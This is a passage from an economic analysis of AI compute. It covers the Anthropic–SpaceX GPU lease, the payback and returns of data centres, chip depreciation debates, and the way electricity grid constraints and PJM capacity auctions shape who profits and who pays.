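Under the original terms, which Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and less in May and June 2026 while SpaceX delivered the capacity. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which compares the two companies' filings, puts the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would pay about $3,850 per GPU a month, or $5.27 an hour.

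By September the most Anthropic might pay under the deal had grown to $84.5 billion, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, and by October it was $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. At the original price per GPU, that would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, though newer chips cost more.

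The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If both agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay at most $18.6 billion between December and the end of May (6 × $3.1 billion), about 15% of the maximum.

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX asked for a short-term deal because it might need the compute back, and that any renewal could be at a lower or higher price. SpaceX also told the American market regulator that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was so scarce.

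### What SpaceX has earned so far

SpaceX's AI division also includes Grok, the social network X and, more recently, the programming tool Cursor. In 2025, before the lease, the division had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of about twice that and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. The table gives figures for the two quarters since the lease began.

| AI division | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
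|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Part from one customer, reportedly Anthropic | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $1.26 billion | profit of roughly $0.4–1.0 billion (estimate) |

Gerut (2026) reports the second-quarter results in *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations*. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports the third-quarter revenue and investment. SpaceX does not name the customer in its accounts, but Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the payments fit the contract.

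The last figure in the table comes from subtraction. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports a third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole company and $2.37 billion for satellite internet, which leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. The same subtraction for the second quarter gives a loss of about $0.54 billion on rockets. If rockets broke even in the third quarter, AI made about $0.4 billion, and if they lost as much as in the second, AI made nearly $1 billion.

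The SpaceX division lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 but became profitable within six months, mainly by letting a competitor use its chips. Owning Colossus had not given SpaceX a leading model, but a company that had one badly needed the computing capacity. The division still invested more than twice its revenue in the third quarter. Most of that money pays for infrastructure that has yet to earn anything, so the quarterly results can't show how quickly SpaceX will recover its investment.

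### Payback in a month or in a year

Two much-repeated claims concern the payback period, the time a project takes to bring in as much cash as it cost. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports a calculation by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would cover the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 in less than a month. The calculation used a low cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which came from an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus.

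The $2.7 million per megawatt can hardly include the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a complete data centre costs $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including $12 million for buildings, land and utility works. Morningstar says SpaceX's cost is a quarter of the industry benchmark. That puts the benchmark at around $11 million, close to Epoch AI's figure for a data centre without computers. SpaceX's spending is also too high for $2.7 million to be the full cost. Its capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the extra gigawatt would have cost $2.7 billion, but the AI division spent almost six times that in the second quarter alone.

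A better estimate needs the size of the leased plant. Morningstar adds that at double the cost, payback would take 2.2 months, which implies about 510 megawatts. (It also implies 1.1 months at the original cost, not less than one.) Anthropic's first announcement described over 220,000 GPUs using just over 300 megawatts, and at that rate 325,000 GPUs need about 440. With Epoch's price for a complete data centre, the working is:

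- 440 MW × $38 million = $16.7 billion, or 13 months of payments
- 510 MW × $38 million = $19.4 billion, or 16 months of payments

Electricity and other running costs would add less than a month to the payback time. SpaceX's executives have promised that each AI investment will pay for itself within a year, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is a little faster than these estimates but quite possible. If SpaceX really spent only $2.7 million per megawatt on buildings and power, and Epoch's figure of $26 million per megawatt on servers and networking, payback would take 10 to 12 months.

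The claim is much less certain for SpaceX's later investments. SpaceX needs a customer who will pay a similar price for every new cluster, and it uses some clusters to train Grok, which earns far less. Even the original lease did not guarantee a full year's payments. By the end of September 2026, SpaceX had received about $6.5 billion from its largest customer, perhaps a third to a half of what the original plant would cost to build.

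### What Anthropic earns from each dollar of compute

SpaceX can charge these prices only if Anthropic can earn more from the chips than it pays for them. A simple measure is Anthropic's revenue divided by its spending on compute. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) puts revenue per dollar of compute at 63 cents for 2025 and $1.81 for the first half of 2026. The quarterly figures below combine the totals in Anthropic's filings with the second-quarter compute bill that Forlini reports.

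| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.43 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.06 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

A ratio below $1 in 2025 meant that Anthropic depended on investors to pay for its chips. It did not mean that the company lost money on each request, because the compute bill includes research. By 2026 customers were paying for the chips and most of the other costs.

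Anthropic's price cuts and discounts explain less than a fifth of the ratio's fall in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that they reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. Without them, the ratio would have been $1.78.

Rijo reported that the other reason is the $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer in the same quarter, so it probably supplied most of this compute. Anthropic has not published the price difference, but a rough upper estimate is possible. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute, $1.6 billion less than it did. If the higher price explains the whole gap, the short-term compute would have cost $3.4 billion at long-term prices, so Anthropic paid about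 50% more for it. Extra research would also lower the ratio, so the true premium may be much smaller.

Anthropic still had reason to pay for expensive compute. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the charge for matching donations, was still 15%, down from 19%. A laboratory that turned the compute down would have had less to sell and might have lost some customers for good.

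### How take-or-pay contracts divide the risk

Unlike SpaceX, the cloud companies lease to Anthropic mainly on take-or-pay terms. Suppose a data centre costs its owner $8.5 billion a year and a laboratory promises to pay $9 billion a year for five years. If the market price of the same compute falls to $5 billion, the laboratory pays $4 billion a year more than a rival that waited. If the price rises to $15 billion, the laboratory saves $6 billion a year that the owner could otherwise have charged.

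A long contract therefore moves the risk of changing prices and weak demand from the owner to the laboratory, along with the chance to profit from a shortage. SpaceX has kept both, so it can ask for a higher price in 2027 if compute is still scarce, but Anthropic can leave if compute has become cheap. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX could end Anthropic's leases before the capacity meant to replace them is ready.

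Owners bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or met local opposition strong enough to block them in 2026, and cites a Bernstein estimate that only about 35% of the pipeline is credible. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to pay the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site for one of Anthropic's partners. Some other suppliers have had to renegotiate their leases and accept later delivery dates.

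Owners also bear the risk that the laboratory can't pay. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, and Parekh reports that Microsoft and Meta have reduced their spending on Claude. A take-or-pay contract protects an owner well if one laboratory's product fails. It gives poor protection if demand for AI falls sharply across the industry, because laboratories would struggle to pay just when owners could find no other customers at the old price.

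The telecoms analyst Craig Moffett argues that a build-out as large as SpaceX's needs customers outside the technology sector, because technology companies cannot support it forever by selling compute to each other. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from other industries. In the third quarter, one customer accounted for about two-thirds of its AI revenue.

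### Specialist clouds and borrowed money

SpaceX can pay for mistakes out of its satellite business, but specialist cloud companies do little except lease out GPUs and have no other large business to draw on. The largest of them, CoreWeave, said in its 2025 prospectus that it expected its contracts to repay the cost of the equipment in about two and a half years on average. Nearly all its revenue came from contracts in which customers had committed in advance.

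CoreWeave's accounts were much weaker than that payback period suggests. In the third quarter of 2025 it made an operating profit of $52 million on revenue of $1.36 billion, but its interest expense was $311 million, about six times that profit, which left nothing for shareholders. Growth explains some of the contrast, since a company opening many sites at once pays for buildings, power and staff before customers start paying. CoreWeave also had signed contracts for another $55.6 billion of revenue.

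Debt magnifies an owner's gains and losses. Suppose an owner buys plant for $10 billion, using $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion borrowed at 8%. Interest is $640 million a year. If the plant earns 12% after allowing for wear, or $1.2 billion, the owner keeps $560 million, a return of 28%. If it earns 6%, or $600 million, that doesn't cover the interest, and the owner's return is −2%. A modest fall in the price of compute can therefore wipe out the owner's profit while the plant is still earning money.

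Relying on a few customers adds to the danger. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for 85% of $103 billion in contracts at Nscale, a newer company, according to a September 2026 headline from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Even the richest companies have begun to use outside investors' money to build data centres. Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. Their joint venture, set up in October 2025, raised most of the money from bond investors. Meta will lease the campus for four years at first, with options to extend. If it leaves early and the site is then worth less than an agreed sum, Meta must make up the difference, up to a limit. Meta therefore keeps a good part of the risk, though little of the borrowing counts as its debt.

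Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that data centres would cost $2.9 trillion worldwide between 2025 and 2028, and that the hyperscalers could pay for about half from their own cash flow. Lenders and outside investors would have to supply the remaining $1.5 trillion. The hyperscalers have since greatly increased their planned spending. SpaceX is also likely to borrow heavily. Gerut cites forecasts that its debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

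Bond finance spreads losses beyond the companies that decide to build data centres. Meta's shareholders lose money if a data centre built with the company's own cash fails, but if it was built with bonds, pension funds and insurers may lose money too. They may then refuse to lend to sound projects.

### Hyperscalers' returns

The hyperscalers do not publish the return on their AI data centres. Amazon comes closest, because it reports the profits of its cloud business, AWS, separately. AWS had an operating profit of about $39.8 billion in 2024 and $45.6 billion (35% of its revenue) in 2025. Most of that profit comes from plant and software that Amazon built before the AI boom.

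Comparing the newer spending with the growth in profit gives a rough estimate of its return. AWS invested more than half of its $108 billion revenue in 2024, or at least $54 billion, and its operating profit rose by $5.8 billion the next year. That is at most 11 cents a year for each dollar invested, which is close to an ordinary return. This figure is before tax but after depreciation, the part of an asset's price that accountants charge against each year's profit. The true return could be higher, because some of the money replaced old servers and some went into sites that had not opened by 2025.

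In Epoch AI's model, a data centre that costs $38 billion to build needs to bring in about $8.5 billion a year. If all of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026, roughly $730 billion, went on such data centres, they would need to bring in about $163 billion a year, and another year of the same spending would double that. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Not all of the spending is for AI, and the hyperscalers also use their chips to improve search, advertising and office software. This does benefit those businesses, but outsiders can't separate the benefit from other causes of their growth.

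Profits are also slow to reflect bad investments. A company that spreads the price of a server over six years deducts only a sixth of it from the first year's profit, and because spending is growing so fast, most of the cost has yet to be deducted. If two-thirds of the $730 billion went on servers and networking, depreciation on that equipment alone would be $81 billion a year if spread over six years, $122 billion over four and $162 billion over three.

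Investors have grown less patient. SpaceX's revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter, but its shares fell by as much as 11% after the results because its capital expenditure was far above what analysts expected. In the autumn the fall spread to the whole sector. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what it would return. The main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. These falls are weak evidence about returns, since share prices also respond to politics and interest rates, and chip makers' profits were still at record levels. But lower share prices and nervous lenders make it more expensive to raise money, which makes the next data centre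 harder to justify.

### How long chips keep earning

A payback period is a poor guide to profit unless we know how long the chips will keep earning afterwards. The table converts payback periods into profit, using the same formula as for yearly costs. It assumes that all the money is spent on chips, that they earn the same amount each year, and that they are worth nothing once they stop earning.

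| Payback period | Return if chips earn for 3 years | For 4 years | For 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 2.5 years | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| 4 years | loses a quarter of the money | 0% | 13% |

If SpaceX recovers its investment in a year, how long its chips last hardly matters. CoreWeave has an expected payback of two and a half years, so its return could range from ordinary to excellent depending on chip life. An owner who needs four years to recover the investment depends completely on old chips staying useful.

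Companies' accounts differ on how long servers will last. CoreWeave and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, while Nebius, a specialist cloud company based in Amsterdam, uses four. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers because AI technology was changing faster. At the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion.

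Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, argued in November 2025 that all these estimates were too long. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year, and he thought the older ones would be worth little after two or three years. He calculated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the time, Burry was betting that AI shares would fall.

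Nvidia replied that its customers choose four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used. That same month, Amin Vahdat, a senior engineer at Google, said the company's own chips, called TPUs, were running at full capacity at seven and eight years old.

Wear alone is unlikely to disable most chips within three years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would cause an interruption each year. Technicians can often get these GPUs working again, so fewer than 9% would need replacing.

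The stronger part of Burry's argument is about price. A seven-year-old chip can be in constant use and still earn very little, because its owner will accept any price above the cost of electricity. But the evidence on lease prices from late 2025 and 2026 goes against him. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in late 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, another customer leased them at 95% of the original price. Amazon cut its H100 prices by up to 45% in June 2025, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving eight H200s, a slightly newer chip, from $34.61 an hour to $39.80. According to Patel, an H100 cost more to lease in mid-2026 than it had three years earlier.

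But customers lease old chips at these prices because they can't get enough new ones, and Burry's prediction is about what will happen when they can. If the lease price of a chip fell by 30% a year, as in the estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, the chip would earn 58% of its six-year income in the first two years. An owner who used six-year depreciation would have charged only a third of the chip's cost against profits by then, so the accounts would overstate early profits and understate later ones.

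Owners who expected their chips to stay useful for five or six years have been right so far, though perhaps by luck. H100s only reached customers in large numbers in 2023, so no one knows yet what a six-year-old H100 will earn, and most of the chips that hyperscalers own are much newer. Each later generation also competes with a far larger stock of chips than the H100 did.

### When a high return is economic rent

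Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of $38 billion of plant at $7.8 billion. At that rate, an owner who earns only an ordinary return recovers the investment in nearly five years. An owner who expects to recover it faster is either taking more risk than Epoch AI assumes or collecting economic rent.

SpaceX seems to be earning far more than its costs. At Epoch's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the plant in the original lease would cost between $3.7 billion and $4.3 billion a year, while Anthropic was to pay $15 billion a year. If the chips lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to as much as $6.6 billion, still less than half of the payments. SpaceX deserves some reward for risk, because Anthropic can leave at short notice. But if Anthropic left after a year and SpaceX could find another customer only at half the price, the new payments of $7.5 billion a year would still cover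 the cost.

CoreWeave and AWS show no such profit in their accounts, and the type of contract is probably a large part of the reason. CoreWeave promised most of its capacity to customers years ahead at fixed prices. SpaceX had a large amount of uncommitted capacity during a shortage, some of it idle because too few people wanted Grok. A laboratory that signed a long contract before the shortage keeps the low price. The economic rent therefore goes to whoever is free to use or sell the compute when it becomes scarce, which may not be the data centre's owner.

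Such rents may not last. Because data centres take almost two years to build, high lease prices in 2026 may only mean that companies ordered too little capacity in 2024. British railway shareholders also had a few very good years while other lines were under construction, but they lost most of their money in the 1840s. If lease prices stay well above the yearly cost until 2029, after two rounds of building, that would be much better evidence that owners have a lasting advantage, such as sites with a power supply that competitors can't match.

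Owners could settle much of the argument by publishing what each year's chips cost and what they have earned since, with income from leasing reported separately from income from the owners' own models. Without such accounts, lease renewals are the best public evidence. From January 2027, SpaceX and Anthropic can give notice or renegotiate the price. If SpaceX can still get about $5 an hour for chips that are by then several years old, owners will have a good case that the shortage is more than brief. If Anthropic leaves and SpaceX has to offer the chips for $2, the original price will look more like luck.

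## Is electricity a lasting constraint, and who profits from it?

Data-centre owners with a secure electricity supply might keep an advantage even once compute is plentiful. Electricity makes up only 7% of an AI data centre's yearly cost, but the project cannot go ahead without it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in storage because it did not have enough buildings with power to plug them into.

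The cost of delay explains why so small an expense matters so much. A site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs its owner about $7.8 billion a year for plant, whether or not the plant runs, and $0.59 billion for electricity. Suppose the grid can connect the site in a year, but another supplier can provide power now at twice the usual price:

- Waiting a year leaves $7.8 billion of plant costs with no revenue to cover them.
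- Paying double for that year adds $0.59 billion to the electricity bill.

If customers pay $8.5 billion a year for the compute, the owner could pay up to about $1.18 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, 14 times the usual 8.34 cents, and still do better by running the site than by waiting.

A careful developer would limit the loss by ordering the servers later. The buildings would still stand idle, costing $1.6 billion a year, and the owner would miss any economic rent from a shortage of compute, which was $1.5 billion in the earlier example. The total of $3.1 billion is still five times the extra electricity bill.

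### How much electricity data centres use

Marciniak cites an estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of world consumption. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The IEA puts the 2025 figure at about 485 terawatt-hours, an increase of 17%. In November 2026 it projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which implies growth of about 16% a year after 2025. AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase. The extra 515 terawatt-hours would run about 73 sites like the one in the example.

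The world could supply that much electricity fairly easily if the demand were spread evenly, but data centres cluster. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024.

Individual sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, 1.4, matches Epoch's estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The current power record is about 1.25 gigawatts, at Colossus 2. If the trend continued, the largest site would have 5 gigawatts of computing equipment by the second half of 2028.

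### How a site gets a grid connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes how power plants and large users connect to the grid, a process that is much the same across the large American grids. The developer applies and joins a queue, usually in order of arrival. Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. Many developers give up when they see this estimate. Those who continue get a second study, which designs the physical connection and prices it. They then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building.

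The wait to connect a typical power plant to the grid grew from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the paperwork alone took a median of 34 months. These delays affect data centres too, because a grid short of generation can't safely take on large new customers. A developer can build the data centre itself in about two years.

Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. In October 2025, data centres were seeking 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Some developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5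 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

Equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that large transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

Other electricity users can face delays too. Marciniak describes a London Assembly report on West London, where a cluster of data centres used up much of the spare grid capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there learned that they might not get a grid connection until 2037. Population growth and electric heating and transport also contributed to the shortage.

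### On-site power and flexible connections

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating electricity on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It planned to keep them as a backup once the grid connection was ready. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, although the grid is usually cheaper and more reliable.

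Developers now also have to wait for gas turbines. Orrerie's *The Power Bill* reports that the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 100 gigawatts of gas-power equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from 83 gigawatts a quarter earlier, and expected to be effectively sold out through 2030. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* describes similar shortages of reciprocating engines, smaller generators that developers can install quickly.

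A data centre can also get round the queue by accepting a connection that the grid can interrupt. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that switches to batteries or generators during the peaks, or does less work, can connect before the upgrades are finished. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that American grids could take on 98 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.5% of their yearly electricity. The real figure is probably lower, because the study did not model bottlenecks on local lines. For a 1-gigawatt data centre, losing 0.5% of a year's work would cost about $43 million, far less than a year's delay.

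Some grid operators now offer such terms. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, has a process designed to give large customers a decision within 90 days. It can also offer them interruptible service for up to seven years while it builds the upgrades, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

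### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM buys capacity as well as electricity. Capacity is a power plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when the grid needs it.

PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve large enough that a shortage should occur on no more than one day in ten years. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough or reaches the highest price it will pay. All accepted owners receive the same price, so a plant that would have stayed open for $50 still gets $325 if PJM has to accept an offer at $325. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their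 customers.

The prices and reserves come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve is the spare capacity above forecast peak demand.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Target reserve | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
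| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

Data centres did not cause all of the first jump. PJM also became stricter that year about how much capacity it credits to each plant, which reduced the supply it counted. The last three prices are at or near a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and the federal regulator. Without the cap, the latest auction would have cleared at about $555, according to Techstrong IT.

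High prices have attracted very few new power plants so far. PJM (2026) reports that new plants and improvements to existing ones supplied 525 megawatts in the July 2026 auction, 0.4% of the total. PJM held that auction only about two years before the capacity was due, which is too late to order a turbine or get through the connection queue. The price cap may also discourage investors.

Most of the extra money therefore goes to existing plants. Capacity of 1,000 megawatts, about one nuclear reactor, earned $10.6 million at the 2024/25 price and will earn $119 million at the 2028/29 price. Much of that increase is economic rent, though some of it keeps open old plants that would otherwise have closed. Owners who sold their capacity in advance receive the price they agreed. Utilities also gain, because regulators allow them to earn a return on the lines and substations they build for data centres.

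For a data centre, $119 million a year is about 1.4% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment. So a price that hurts factories and households does almost nothing to discourage the data centres driving it up.

### What other customers pay

Joseph Bowring, who leads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion (38%) of the cost of the July 2026 auction and $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost of the last four auctions. Divided equally among PJM's 67 million people, $6.3 billion is $94 each per year. Households pay less than that directly, because businesses, including the data centres, pay a large part.

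The price cap hides some of data centres' effect on the cost of the auction. On Bowring's figures, the July auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centres. PJM calculated that with them, but without the cap, it would have cost $29.7 billion, Utility Dive reports. If the price without data centres would have been below the cap anyway, data centres would have added nearly $20 billion to the cost of an uncapped auction.

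Customers are also paying for data centres that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion was for future ones, according to Utility Dive. The forecasts behind these purchases are unreliable. PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of its target in July. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers so much that the shortfall might be as small as 630 megawatts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

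Capacity is only part of an electricity bill, so household bills rise much less than capacity prices. Energy Central reports that, after the July 2025 auction, PJM expected bills to rise by 1.5–5% for some customers. Capacity prices affect large industrial customers more. One energy company estimates that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

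Household bills can rise even if data centres pay every cost that regulators assign to them. A study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak summarises, found that data centres there were paying their full cost of service. Yet it estimated that future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill, because everyone would pay more for scarce electricity and for new plants and lines.

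The wait to connect new power plants to the grid also raises the cost. Works in Progress estimates that the 2025/26 auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting five years or more. Data centres and households would therefore both benefit from faster connections, even though they compete for the same electricity.

### Making large users pay

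In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that the pledge is voluntary. Bowring thinks companies can't keep it under PJM's present rules, because one auction sets the price for everyone. He wants data centres to bring their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

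In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. White & Case defines these as customers with a peak demand above 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines. The order to PJM, one of the six, calls for agreements that make large customers bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). In November PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users in a single one-year review. Other operators proposed rules under which large users bring their own capacity, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

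Paying for a connection does not cover a data centre's effect on capacity prices. PJM therefore plans a special purchase of new capacity, starting in March 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. The latest version of the plan (PJM, 2026) would divide the cost among areas according to the growth of their large customers. Data centres could easily pay this cost themselves, because even at the maximum price, 1,000 megawatts would cost $203 million a year, or 2.4% of a data centre's yearly cost.

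Making sure that data centres pay for PJM's backstop auction is difficult, because PJM bills electricity suppliers and the states decide how suppliers divide the bill between data centres and households. The scheme's success therefore depends on state rules, as PJM acknowledged in its first proposal (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In October FERC rejected most of a stricter PJM plan, which would have cut off large customers first if they had not brought matching generation, because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

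In July 2025 Ohio's regulator made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they don't use it. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, which showed that many had been speculative. The rule also protects households if a data centre never opens. Ireland goes further and requires new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to the most power they can draw from the grid.

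Large customers can also pay too much. Utility Dive reports that Microsoft, which says it is committed to paying for its infrastructure, told FERC that charges proposed by a Wisconsin transmission company could make large users pay twice.

### How long the shortage could last

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. One reason to agree is that delay is so costly for AI companies that they can justify buying small generators, batteries and solar panels that would be too expensive for most factories. The amount of power needed is also manageable. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generation capacity. Anthropic gave a higher estimate in 2025 of at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. On paper, Duke's 98 gigawatts of flexible capacity would cover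 either estimate.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes the opposite view and calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. The long waits for transformers and turbines support this, and money can't shorten them much until manufacturers build new factories. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because a boom in orders around 2000 ended in a glut. PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038, far more than the shortfall it is struggling to fill.

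The disagreement is partly about what counts as a constraint. A project in Virginia can wait years for power while American AI as a whole keeps growing, because other companies build in Texas or generate their own power. So far, shortages have delayed many projects, but the largest sites have kept doubling in size every ten months.

Lower demand forecasts are harder to interpret. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for peak demand in summer 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6%, partly because it had begun to check data-centre requests more strictly, Power Magazine reports. Jefferies attributed the lower forecasts to delays, not weak demand, according to Utility Dive. If Jefferies is right, the forecasts understate the shortage, because they leave out data centres that can't get power by the forecast year.

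The profit from owning a grid connection depends on how quickly the alternatives improve. If on-site power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and grid power costs 8.34 cents, the 1-gigawatt site would pay $0.47 billion more a year for on-site power. A developer who can get turbines will pay at most that much extra for a grid connection, but one who can't may lose $3 billion or more by waiting a year. The economic rent from a connection should therefore fall sharply as turbine makers catch up with demand, perhaps around 2030. Former bitcoin miners, some of which now lease their sites to AI companies, may be earning their highest profits now.

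### China's power and shortage of chips

China has much less trouble adding electricity. Azhar cites figures from the energy research group Ember showing that China added 355 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, compared with 29 in the United States, and that its total has grown about sevenfold since 2000. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their full capacity, but its lead over the United States would still be very large after adjusting for that.

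But China is short of advanced chips because American export controls limit what its companies can buy and its own factories can't yet make enough good ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is an example of this shortage.

Plentiful power makes inferior chips more useful. If a Chinese chip needed three times as much electricity for the same work, the 1-gigawatt site in the example would cost $1.18 billion more a year, an increase of 14% on $8.5 billion. A company could tolerate that disadvantage. But electricity can't make up for chips that nobody has manufactured. Azhar expects China's ability to add power quickly to become a major advantage once it has competitive chips. Until then, the power is worth little to China's AI companies, and American chip designers collect rents that Chinese power companies can't.

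### The Gulf's energy and money

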